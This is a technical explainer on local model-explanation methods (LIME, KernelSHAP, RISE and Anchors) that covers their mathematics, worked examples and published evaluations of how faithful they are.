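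Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They note that no combination of patches can express the sepia rule, and they warn that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the instance. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the sampled inputs and showing the result to the user. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. For "not bad", R² is 0.42 with equal weights and 0.65 with halved weights, so either figure would give a user some warning. The two can't be compared directly, because the second is higher partly as a result of giving so little weight to the sentence with neither word, where the surrogate's error grew from 0.225 to 0.4.

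### The 2016 faithfulness test

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by applying it to models whose workings they could read. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and limited both kinds of model to at most 10 features for any one review. They then used LIME to select 10 features per prediction and measured recall, the share of the features the model used that appeared in the explanation. With 15,000 samples per explanation, average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews.

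One competing method removed features greedily, one after another, until the prediction changed. It did much worse on decision trees, because changing a single feature often leaves a tree's output the same. LIME avoids this problem by removing words in combination, and the test is good evidence that this works.

In other ways the test was easy. A logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, so a linear surrogate suits it unusually well. The explanation could also list as many features as the model was allowed to use. If a tree used four words for a review, LIME could list those four and six irrelevant ones and still achieve 100% recall. Recall also ignores the sign and size of the weights, so an explanation could score well even if it gave "excellent" a negative weight by mistake.

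A second test from the same paper did depend on the weights, and it included models that can't be read directly, such as a random forest that used word embeddings. Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user then tried to identify such predictions by removing the same features from LIME's linear surrogate and checking whether its prediction changed. LIME outperformed the other methods for every model on both datasets. Both tests used small classifiers from 2016, and neither measured whether the individual weights were right.

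### Choosing which explanations to read

One explanation says little about how a model behaves in general, and nobody will read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure called submodular pick, which selects a small set of explanations that together cover the important features. (They later tested it with crowd workers recruited online, who compared and repaired newsgroup classifiers.) It takes a budget B, the number of explanations a person is willing to read, and works as follows:

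1. Explain every instance in a dataset and put the absolute weights in a table W, with a row for each instance and a column for each feature.
2. Give feature j an importance I_j, the square root of the sum of its column.
3. Define the coverage of a set of instances as the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of their explanations.
4. Add the instance that increases coverage most, and repeat until there are B instances.

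Suppose we have explanations for four film reviews. The first mentions "boring" and "plot", the second "boring", "plot" and "acting", the third "plot" and "acting", and the fourth only "price". Every word has a weight of 1 in each explanation that mentions it. The importance scores are then 1.73 for "plot", 1.41 for "boring", 1.41 for "acting" and 1 for "price". The procedure picks the second review first, with a coverage of 4.56. The first and third reviews would then add no coverage, so it picks the fourth next.

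Finding the best set takes too much computation for large datasets. The step-by-step choice is still guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best coverage, because the gain from adding an instance never increases as the set grows, a property called submodularity.

In a simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues trained pairs of random forests that did equally well on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on test data, because some features were misleading. A simulated user identified the better forest more often from LIME explanations chosen by submodular pick than from a random selection, especially when shown only a few explanations. Submodular pick needs features that recur across instances, as words do. A patch in one photograph has no counterpart in another, a problem Ribeiro and colleagues left to future work.

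### KernelSHAP: the same regression with different weights

LIME's coefficients depend on a kernel that somebody has to choose. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, takes its kernel from the Shapley value, the method of dividing a joint result that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had applied to single predictions. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a special case of LIME with no complexity penalty. A mask that keeps k of the d features has the weight

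(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of masks of that size. With 10 features, a mask that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014, or 70 times less. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features disappear. KernelSHAP gives a nearly empty input the same weight as a nearly complete one, so its kernel isn't local in LIME's sense.

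A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution when it is added, taken over every possible order of the features. The feature is equally likely to take any position in the order, so each size of the set added before it gets the same total weight. There are far more medium-sized sets than very small or very large ones, so each medium-sized set gets less weight.

If k is 0 or d, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so KernelSHAP requires the surrogate to match the model exactly on those two masks. The constant w0 must equal the output with every feature removed, and the coefficients must add up to the real prediction minus that output.

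For "not bad", these conditions fix w0 at 0.4 and the sum of the coefficients at 0.5. The two remaining masks have equal weight, which gives 0.35 for "not" and 0.15 for "bad". The equal-weight fit gives the same coefficients, but only because there are two features. With three, an equal-weight fit averages a feature's effect over the four possible combinations of the others, weighting each by 1/4. The Shapley value is also an average over these combinations, but the weights are 1/3 when the other two features are both present or both absent, and 1/6 when only one of them is present.

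The KernelSHAP surrogate is exact for the full sentence and for the sentence with neither word. When only one of the words is present, it is less accurate than either LIME surrogate. It predicts 0.75 for "not" alone and 0.55 for "bad" alone, but the real scores are 0.3 and 0.1. Its coefficients are best read as each word's share of the rise from 0.4 to 0.9, because they poorly predict how deleting a word would change the score.

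If the regression uses every mask, the coefficients equal the Shapley values exactly. There are usually too many masks for that, so KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of masks. As in the "or" example, the result also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two features, x1·x2, at an instance where both are 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature has the same value in the baseline and the instance, so the second gets all the credit.

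### RISE: averaging masks without fitting a model

An image explanation from LIME can only be as precise as its superpixels, and their edges may not match the regions the model relies on. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid superpixels and also do without a surrogate. RISE stands for randomized input sampling for explanation. It gives each pixel a score equal to the model's average output over the masks that keep that pixel:

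S(pixel) = E[f(image × mask) | the mask keeps the pixel]

Hiding pixels independently would cause two problems. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels and therefore 2^50176 masks, far too many to sample well, and scattered changes to single pixels can affect a classifier's output in odd ways. RISE therefore builds its masks from a coarse grid:

1. Draw a small grid, such as 8 × 8, and set each cell to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise.
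2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blending smoothly between neighbouring cells.
3. Crop it to the size of the image at a random offset, so that the cell boundaries fall in different places each time.
4. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens some regions to black and dims others, and query the model.
5. After N masks, add them together, each multiplied by the model's output for it, and divide by N and by the average value of the mask.

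The result is a heatmap with no superpixel edges. Petsiuk and colleagues applied the method to a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, had also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. They suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

In the "not bad" example with p = 0.5, the score for "not" is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.6, and the score for "bad" is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5. These are closely related to LIME's equal-weight coefficients. If each feature is present or absent independently with probability p, then

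RISE score = average output over all masks + (1 − p) × equal-weight coefficient

Here the average output is 0.425, and adding half of 0.35 or half of 0.15 gives the two scores. So, apart from sampling error and the smoothing of the masks, RISE ranks features in the same order as an unweighted linear fit on the same grid. It misses the interaction between "not" and "bad" for the same reason the linear fit does. The formula also shows that a pixel with no effect on the model scores the average output, not zero, so only the differences between pixels in a RISE map are meaningful.

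Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE matched or outperformed other methods, including some that use a network's internals. Part of their evidence comes from removing pixels in order of importance and measuring how fast the model's confidence falls. That test alters images in much the same way as RISE, which may have given RISE an advantage. RISE is still used as a baseline. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it, with 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid, to check whether methods that use a network's internals are more faithful than one that only queries the network.

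### Replacing the linear surrogate

Knab and colleagues list nearly 50 variants of LIME and classify them by the step they change. Many keep the linear surrogate and try to improve the samples or the kernel, often to reduce the variation between runs. Others replace the surrogate with a quadratic formula, a set of connected line segments, a decision tree or a random forest. It is hard to tell which of these changes are worth making, because about half of the variants have no public code and many of the papers compare their method only with the original LIME.

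A quadratic surrogate has a term for each pair of features, so it can reproduce the "not bad" scores exactly. But a passage of 50 words has 1,225 pairs, and a reader can't take in that many weights. A decision tree can express the same interaction more readably by testing first whether "not" is present and then whether "bad" is. The tree needs four leaves for two words, but a model with many interactions may need a tree too large for anyone to read.

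In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene compared surrogate models for four classifiers that detect network attacks. They drew 5,000 altered inputs per explanation from each of five probability distributions. With three of the distributions, decision-tree surrogates had an R² close to 1 for all four classifiers. Ridge regression did much worse in some settings, with an R² as low as 0.047 for a boosted-tree classifier.

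An R² of 0.047 means the linear explanation was practically worthless there. The result for the trees is less impressive than it looks, because Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene define R² on the altered inputs, which are normally the same ones the surrogate was fitted to, and a tree with enough leaves can memorise 5,000 examples. A fair comparison would use fresh samples and limit the trees to a size a person could read. The experiment also covered only three instances, one from each of three traffic classes.

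Another repair keeps the linear surrogate but fits it to log-odds instead of probabilities, for the same reason that ICE plots sometimes use them. Suppose a spam filter is a logistic regression in which each of two words adds 3 to the log-odds, starting from −2. The probability of spam is 0.12 with neither word, 0.73 with one and 0.98 with both. The first word adds 0.61 to the probability and the second only 0.25, so no linear model fits exactly, and the coefficients depend on the kernel. In log-odds, each word adds exactly 3, so a linear model fits perfectly under any kernel. Sarpong and Commey define attributions for multiclass models in terms of the logit, the network's raw score for a class before it is converted to a probability. Changing the scale doesn't remove a real interaction, though, such as the one between "not" and "bad".

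Explaining one class at a time also makes it hard to distinguish between two likely classes. Sokol and Flach imagine a classifier that gives 49% to "Labrador retriever" and 48% to "golden retriever". A surrogate for the first class can contrast it only with all the other classes combined, so it doesn't show why the Labrador scored higher than the golden retriever. Separate surrogates for the two breeds may select different patches, which makes them hard to compare.

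LIMEtree deals with this by fitting one regression tree whose leaves each hold the probabilities of several classes. The program deepens the tree until it matches the sampled outputs closely enough. For each leaf, it then finds the image with the fewest hidden patches that reaches that leaf, queries the model on that image and stores the model's output in the leaf. Sokol and Flach call this perfect fidelity, but it holds for only one image per leaf, and the model may give different outputs for other images that reach the same leaf. A reader can compare two leaves to see which patches must be hidden to change one label into another.

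A linear surrogate can also compare two classes if it is fitted to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Each patch's weight then shows how much that patch shifts the prediction towards one breed over the other. If the network uses a softmax, this log ratio equals the difference between the two classes' logits, so someone with only API access can calculate that difference from the returned probabilities.

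## How does Anchors find conditions that keep a prediction fixed?

LIME gives "not" a positive weight in "This is not bad", but a reader can't tell from the weight which other sentences it applies to. Someone who applies it to "This is not good" will expect "not" to push that prediction toward positive too. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, use this problem to argue for explanations in the form of if-then rules, which they call anchors. For "This is not bad", the anchor is "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, the model predicts positive". As long as both words are present, the rest of the sentence can change and the prediction will almost always stay the same.

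### Precision and coverage

A rule A is a list of conditions that are all true of the instance, such as "the word 'bad' is present" or "income is between £28,000 and £37,000". Write A(z) = 1 if an input z meets every condition and 0 if it doesn't. The method draws altered inputs at random from a perturbation distribution D, and D(z|A) is the same distribution restricted to inputs that satisfy A. Two quantities describe the rule:

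prec(A) = E over D(z|A) of [f(z) = f(x)]

cov(A) = E over D(z) of A(z)

As before, the square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Precision is therefore the share of altered inputs that receive the same prediction as the instance, counting only those that satisfy the rule. Coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule. Here f returns a label instead of a score, so Anchors works even with an API that returns only labels.

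A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, a threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Many rules may qualify. A rule that lists every feature of the instance always does, because only the instance satisfies it, but it is useless for predicting anything else. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, an earlier workshop version of the method, dealt with this by looking for the shortest rule that was precise enough. The 2018 version looks for the one with the highest coverage. Since the program can only estimate precision from samples, it asks for a confidence of 1 − δ that the rule meets the threshold:

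maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The "not bad" example is small enough to work out exactly. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model's scores become a positive label when both words are present and a negative label in the other three cases. Suppose the perturbation distribution keeps each word with probability one half:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 1/4 | 1 |
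| "not" is present | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "bad" is present | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both are present | 1 | 1/4 |

Only the last rule reaches 0.95, so it is the anchor. It captures the interaction between the two words, which LIME's linear surrogate had to split between their separate weights.

### The search

A passage of 50 different words has more than a quadrillion possible rules, so the program builds rules up one condition at a time:

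1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend each current rule by one more condition that is true of the instance, in every possible way.
3. Estimate the precision of these candidates and keep the B most precise.
4. Check whether any of them meets the threshold τ. If so, record the one with the highest coverage.
5. Repeat from step 2, discarding any candidate whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor so far. Stop when no candidates are left.

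The discarding in step 5 is safe because adding a condition can never increase a rule's coverage.

Step 3 uses most of the queries. Testing every candidate equally often would waste queries on clearly poor rules, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name refers to a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and wants to find the one that pays best. Each candidate rule is a machine, or "arm". To pull an arm, the program draws an altered input that satisfies the rule and queries the model. The reward is 1 if the model gives the altered input the same label as the original instance and 0 otherwise, so the arm's average reward is the rule's precision.

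The program decides which arm to pull with KL-LUCB, an algorithm that Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013. It keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To find the single best rule, it repeats three steps:

1. Take the rule with the highest estimated precision and, from the others, the one with the highest upper bound.
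2. Pull each of the two arms once and update their intervals.
3. Stop when the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than ε.

The chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's with probability at least 1 − δ. The tolerance ε matters because some candidates are equally good. In the example, "not" and "bad" both have a precision of exactly 1/2, so no amount of sampling would show that one is better. A version of the algorithm chooses the best B rules.

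In step 4 of the main search, if a rule's interval contains τ (0.95 here), the program keeps sampling until the whole interval is above or below τ. This takes more queries when the rule's precision is closer to τ. If the true precision were 0.95 or lower, the chance of 59 matching labels in a row would be under 5%, so about 60 queries can be enough when every label matches. When 96% of the labels match, the same standard of evidence takes about 2,700 queries. The real algorithm needs more in both cases because it checks many rules repeatedly.

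Ribeiro and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| τ | 0.95 | The precision a rule needs to count as an anchor |
| B | 10 | The number of candidate rules kept after each round |
| ε | 0.1 | How far the kept candidates may fall short of the most precise ones |
| δ | 0.05 | The accepted chance that a conclusion drawn from the samples is wrong |

The tolerance ε affects only which candidates the search keeps after a round, and a finished rule still has to pass the 0.95 check. At these settings, each explanation in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test how much the results depend on the settings.

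Beam search keeps ten candidates instead of one. With B = 1, the search is greedy and can't undo a bad first choice. Suppose a model labels a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "great" and at least two of the words "fresh", "kind", "quick" and "warm". The instance contains all seven words, and each altered copy keeps each word with probability one half. "Great" alone has a precision of 0.77, while "not" and "bad" each have a precision of 0.67. A greedy search therefore starts with "great" and ends with a three-word rule, such as "great", "fresh" and "kind", whose coverage is 1/8. Beam search also keeps "not" after the first round, so in the second it finds the rule "not" and "bad", which has twice the coverage.

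### A sufficient condition is different from a weight

An anchor lists conditions that are together enough to produce the label. Unlike LIME, which gives each feature a weight, it does not rank or score the conditions. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat Anchors as a borderline case in their survey of feature scores. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) proposes a general measure called local sufficiency, which equals precision for an anchor.

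Knowing that a condition is sufficient can be more useful than knowing that it matters. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model that answered questions about a photograph. The model correctly answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was the single word "What". The model also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" A high weight on "What" would have hinted at the problem, but the anchor shows that the word alone was enough to produce "dog" almost every time. Another model predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. One anchor for "re-arrested" included being male and black, and Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail decisions.

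A rule also makes clear which inputs it applies to. This may be why people and simulated users usually predicted a model's behaviour more accurately from anchors than from LIME's weights.

The missing numbers are sometimes a loss, though. After the cut-off, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "positive", so an anchor can't show that a feature moves the model from near certainty to doubt. An anchor is also only a sufficient condition, so the prediction may or may not change when one of its conditions fails. In the earlier "or" example, the model returns 1 if either of two features is true. Both are true in the instance, and "x1 is true" and "x2 is true" are each anchors with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/2. The program returns only one of them. A reader who sees only "x1 is true" may wrongly conclude that x2 is irrelevant, or that the prediction would change if x1 were false. The anchor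 is still an improvement on occlusion, which gives both features a score of zero here, but it identifies only one of the two features that are each enough to fix the prediction.

### Long rules and conflicting rules

Anchors is least helpful for predictions that almost went the other way. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For a 28-to-37-year-old husband with a blue-collar job and a high-school education, it gave a probability of 0.57. Nearly any change to his details reversed the prediction, so the anchor had to fix nine of his 12 attributes:

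- his country, age band, race and sex
- his education and occupation
- his marital status and relationship, which are separate columns in the data
- his low capital losses

This rule is accurate but applies to very few other people. A reader learns little from it except that the case was close, which was already clear from the 0.57. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using LIME in such cases because its weights at least show which way each attribute pushed the prediction, although a reader may still apply those weights too widely.

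Anchors can also conflict with each other. One rule may predict "high income" and another "low income", and a new person may satisfy both. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because precise rules with different predictions can share few inputs. Suppose two such rules each have a coverage of 0.10 and a precision of 0.95, measured on the same population of inputs. The model gives each input only one label, so any input that satisfies both rules is an error for at least one of them. Each rule is wrong on 5% of the inputs it covers, or 0.005 of the population. The overlap is therefore at most 0.01 of the population, a tenth of the inputs each rule covers. Their other reason is that submodular pick, the selection procedure they introduced with LIME, tends to select rules that overlap little. If a conflict occurs, they recommend warning the user and perhaps raising τ.

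Conflicts do occur by a stricter standard. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, count two rules as conflicting if they predict different classes and some possible input satisfies both. They tested Anchors and found that it produces such conflicts. The inputs that satisfy both rules may be rare, so this finding doesn't contradict the calculation above. But a collection of anchors can't safely be used together as rules for predicting the model's output, because two anchors may predict different classes for the same input.

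### The guarantee depends on how the inputs are altered

The 95% figure applies only to inputs drawn from the perturbation distribution, so changing the distribution can change the anchor. In the "not bad" example, the precision of the rule "'not' is present" equals the probability that "bad" is kept when the input is altered. If each word is kept with probability 0.5, the rule's precision is 0.5. Raising that probability to 0.96 raises the precision to 0.96, which makes "not" alone an anchor even though the model hasn't changed.

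For text, the 2018 paper replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. For tables, it fixes the columns named in the rule and fills the other columns from a single row of real data. For images, it superimposes another picture on the patches outside the rule. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022), a mathematical analysis of the released software for text, reports that the software works differently. By default, it gives each word outside the rule a one-half probability of being replaced with the placeholder "UNK". It also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because coverage takes a lot of computation and the user may not have a collection of documents to compute it from.

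Lopardo and colleagues studied a simplified version of Anchors that checks every possible rule, and found that it can omit a word the model requires if the word occurs too often. For example, a model might label a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs four times, the chance that the program replaces all four copies is 1/16, or 6.25%. The rule "'good' is present" then has a precision of 93.75%, which is too low, so the anchor has to include "very". Adding a fifth "very" cuts the chance to 1/32 and raises the precision to 96.9%, which is high enough for the anchor to omit "very". Lopardo and colleagues saw the same switch when they ran the released software 100 times on each version of the review. LIME doesn't have this problem because it removes all copies of a word together.

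The analysis also shows that, for a linear classifier, the simplified version chooses only words that push towards the prediction, starting with those whose weight, multiplied by a measure of the word's rarity, is highest. The released software follows this ranking less closely. Lopardo and colleagues compared its anchors for a logistic regression with the top words in the ranking. They measured overlap as the number of words in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.35 on Yelp reviews, and 0.80 on those that the model classified with a confidence below 0.75. When the model is very confident, many short rules pass the threshold, and the software picks among them more or less at random. It can even include a word that the model doesn't use.

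### How often do anchors fail an exact test?

Sampling can show that a rule usually holds, but it can't prove that the rule has no exceptions. Someone who has the model itself can sometimes prove this. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) translated boosted-tree models into logical formulas. They used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for any possible input that meets an anchor's conditions but gets a different prediction.

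One example uses a small model that classifies animals. For a pit viper, which the model labels a reptile, Anchors returned the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian. The solver produced a longer rule with no exceptions: "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail".

Ignatiev and colleagues repeated the test on five datasets, each with its own model of 50 shallow trees per class. They explained every distinct row, between 778 and 5,579 per dataset. An anchor failed if the solver found at least one exception.

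| Dataset | What the model predicts | Anchors that failed | Average conditions in an anchor | Average conditions in an exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | A loan turning out bad | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | Re-arrest after prison | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending by defendants | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German | Credit risk | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

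This test is much stricter than the standard Anchors uses. A rule with a precision of 0.95 is allowed to have exceptions, but here a single exception counts as a failure, even if it is a combination of values that no real person has. The high failure rates in the table therefore show that anchors are rarely sufficient without exception, not that they mislead people about 99% of predictions on the recidivism data. The lending model was different probably because it depends heavily on one number. For a similar model, Ribeiro and colleagues had found that a very high or very low credit score determined the prediction by itself.

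Ignatiev and colleagues also tested LIME, treating its top features as a rule. Between 24.0% and 94.1% of these rules failed, depending on the dataset. LIME's failure rate was lower than that of Anchors on four of the five datasets.

The exact rules come from a simple procedure. The program starts with all the instance's feature values as conditions and removes one. If the solver finds an input that meets the remaining conditions and gets a different prediction, the program puts the condition back. It does this once for each feature. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, calls the result an abductive explanation, also known as a sufficient reason. It is a set S of features such that

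for every possible input z: if z_i = x_i for all i in S, then f(z) = f(x)

and no feature can be removed from S without breaking this. Such a rule has a precision of 1 under any perturbation distribution, so nobody has to defend a choice of distribution.

The solver needs a formula for the whole model, which a customer with only an API doesn't have. It also adds computing time. On the German credit data, finding an anchor took 0.39 seconds on average and repairing it took another 8.26 seconds, even with these small models. Marques-Silva says the best-known limitation of formal methods is that they scale poorly to complex models.

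A fairer comparison would let both methods produce rules with exceptions. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) makes such a comparison, using a method that computes short rules with provable precision, which can be below 1. It ran Anchors at its usual precision threshold of 0.95 on decision trees up to 16 levels deep. The anchors were longer and less precise than the other method's rules, even when both methods assumed the same uniform distribution of inputs. They also often included features that the tree hadn't tested on its way to the prediction. This is stronger evidence against Anchors than the table above because it tests the method on the kind of rule it is designed to find, although it covers only decision trees.

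*ReasonX* (2026) gets its rules from a decision tree fitted to the model's predictions. In a comparison over 100 test instances, anchors were shorter on average, but ReasonX's rules had higher precision and coverage, and it produced them ten to a hundred times faster. Anchors always returns a rule, whereas ReasonX sometimes returned none because the tree's confidence for an instance was too low.

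In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if the models consistent with it form a less complex set than the models consistent with the prediction alone. They prove that anchors are not informative if the model might be a decision tree of any depth, but become informative if the tree is known to be shallow. This is roughly because a very deep tree can put a tiny box around any input and give it any label, while using very little of the 5% of exceptions that the anchor permits. An outsider with an anchor therefore learns how the model treats most inputs drawn from the perturbation distribution, but can't be certain about any other single input without querying the model on it or knowing more about the model.

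### Reusing old rules to save queries

Anchors is expensive when each query is slow. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, needed 513 seconds on average to explain one sentiment prediction by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta. They reduced this to 59 seconds, a speed-up of 8.74 times with 87% fewer samples, by starting the search from a stored rule instead of an empty one. Their program works as follows:

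1. Explain the first inputs in the usual way. For each, also store an unfinished rule from partway through the search, with a precision of about 0.8.
2. For a new input, find the most similar earlier input. If none is similar enough, run the full search.
3. Replace each condition in the stored rule with the most similar feature of the new input. For instance, a rule that required "best" in one review might require "nice" in another.
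4. Add further conditions until the rule reaches a precision of 0.95.

Unfinished rules are more useful to store than finished ones because they have fewer conditions and so fit more inputs. The final rule must still pass the precision check on the new input, but it may contain a poorly matched condition. For Llama 3, the average rule grew from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09.

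The gains were smaller in other tests. The speed-up was about 2 times for three models of tabular data and an image classifier, and 1.69 times for a random forest that handles text. For Gemma-2-2B, a smaller language model from Google, it was 4.56 times on one set of film reviews, where coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13, and 2.91 times on news articles, with almost no loss of coverage.

The method saves time only after roughly the first 100 inputs of each kind, so it doesn't help a customer who disputes a single decision. Yu and colleagues report using δ = 0.6 and describe it as the default, whereas the 2018 paper used 0.05. By their own definition, 0.6 would require only 40% confidence that a rule meets the threshold. They applied the same value to both methods, so the comparison of speeds may still be fair, but the running times don't show how long either method would take at the original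 95% confidence.

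## How near is "local", and what sets it?

ICE, LIME and Anchors are all local methods, but the inputs they query can differ greatly from the instance being explained. For a loan application with 12 numerical columns, an ICE curve for income varies the applicant's income across its whole range and holds the other 11 columns fixed. An anchor with three conditions holds three columns and lets the other nine vary freely. LIME may change every column at once. With its usual four bins per column, a sampled value falls outside the applicant's bin three times in four, so an average sample differs from the applicant in nine of the 12 columns.

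| Method | What moves | How far it moves | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | One feature | Across its whole range | The grid of values |
| LIME | Any number of features at once | As far as the sampler reaches, with less weight further out | The sampler and the kernel width |
| Anchors | Every feature outside the rule | As far as the perturbation distribution reaches | The rule's conditions |

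### One curve with two correct slopes

A model with a single feature shows how much the distance can matter. Let f(x) = x³ − x, and suppose we want to explain its output at x = 0. A program draws values of x from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation s, queries the model and fits a straight line by least squares. Because the samples are centred on zero, the slope of the line is

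slope = E[x · f(x)] / E[x²] = (E[x⁴] − E[x²]) / E[x²]

For a Gaussian, E[x²] = s² and E[x⁴] = 3s⁴, so the slope is 3s² − 1. The table also gives the line's R².

| Standard deviation s | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.97 | 0.999 |
| 0.3 | −0.73 | 0.92 |
| 0.577 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.56 |

The line at s = 0.3 shows the output falling as x increases, while the line at s = 1 shows it rising. Both are correct at their own scale, because the curve falls between about −0.58 and 0.58 and rises on either side. At s = 0.577 the falling and rising parts cancel, and the flat line wrongly suggests that x doesn't matter.

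LIME usually samples widely and then narrows the neighbourhood by weighting. Its software takes the square root of the exponential kernel given earlier, so a sample at distance D has weight exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width. Weighting Gaussian samples with standard deviation s has the same effect as drawing them from a narrower Gaussian with variance s²ν²/(s² + ν²), so the kernel can only shrink the neighbourhood set by the sampler. If s = 1, a width of 0.31 gives a slope of about −0.74, a width of 1 gives 0.5, and an unlimited width gives 2.

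An ICE plot would show the whole curve and let the reader choose which part to look at, which works here because there is only one feature. Anchors needs a label, so suppose the model outputs only whether the value is below 1, which is true at x = 0. With s = 0.3, almost every sample gets the same label, so the empty rule is already an anchor. With s = 1, the empty rule has a precision of 0.91, below the usual threshold of 0.95, so the anchor needs a condition such as "x is below 1". Anchors has no kernel width, but its region still depends on how widely someone chose to sample.

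### Even a linear model can lose a feature

A linear model, f(x) = a1·x1 + … + ad·xd + b, has the same slopes everywhere, so the size of the neighbourhood shouldn't affect its explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, tested whether this holds for LIME on tables. To make the mathematics tractable, they assumed Gaussian data, measured distance between the actual values and left out the penalty on the surrogate's weights. They proved that, with enough samples, LIME's coefficient for feature j settles close to a fixed value, which simplifies to

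a_j × (weighted mean of x_j inside the instance's bin − weighted mean of x_j outside it)

Here a_j is the partial derivative of the model with respect to x_j, or the rate at which the output changes when only x_j changes. So each LIME coefficient is proportional to the corresponding derivative, and a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero. Both properties are desirable, but the multiplier in brackets differs between features. It appears because the input to LIME's surrogate records only whether x_j is in the instance's bin, not its value. In one test, the model was 10·x1 − 10·x2 with eight unused features. At a width of 1, LIME gave x1 a coefficient of about 11.4 and x2 about −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

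The multiplier can also be zero. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the instance's value is 0.5. Its quartile bin runs from 0 to 0.67. The kernel shifts the centre of the weighted samples from 0 towards 0.5, and at a width of 0.69 that centre is 0.34, the middle of the bin. The samples on either side of the bin then balance, so the means inside and outside are equal and the coefficient is zero, however large a_j is. In the test above, Garreau and von Luxburg changed the width from 1 to 0.53, and x2 disappeared from the explanation while x1 kept its coefficient. With a far smaller width, every sample with appreciable weight is in the instance's bin for every feature, and the surrogate is a constant.

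Binning also makes the surrogate usually wrong at the instance itself, no matter how many samples LIME draws. For the linear model, the surrogate's prediction there equals the model's output at the weighted average of the values in each bin. If f(x) = 10x, the instance's value is again 0.5 and there is no distance weighting, the average value in the bin is 0.32, so the surrogate predicts 3.2 when the true output is 5. The error is zero only if the instance lies at the average or if errors in different features cancel.

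*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) next analysed the software's different distance measure, in which D² is the number of columns where a sample is in a different bin from the instance. A value in the neighbouring bin is therefore as "far" as one at the other end of the range. For a linear model, the multiplier becomes the average value in the instance's bin minus the mean of the averages in the other bins. It no longer depends on the width, so no choice of width can make a linear feature vanish under the default weights.

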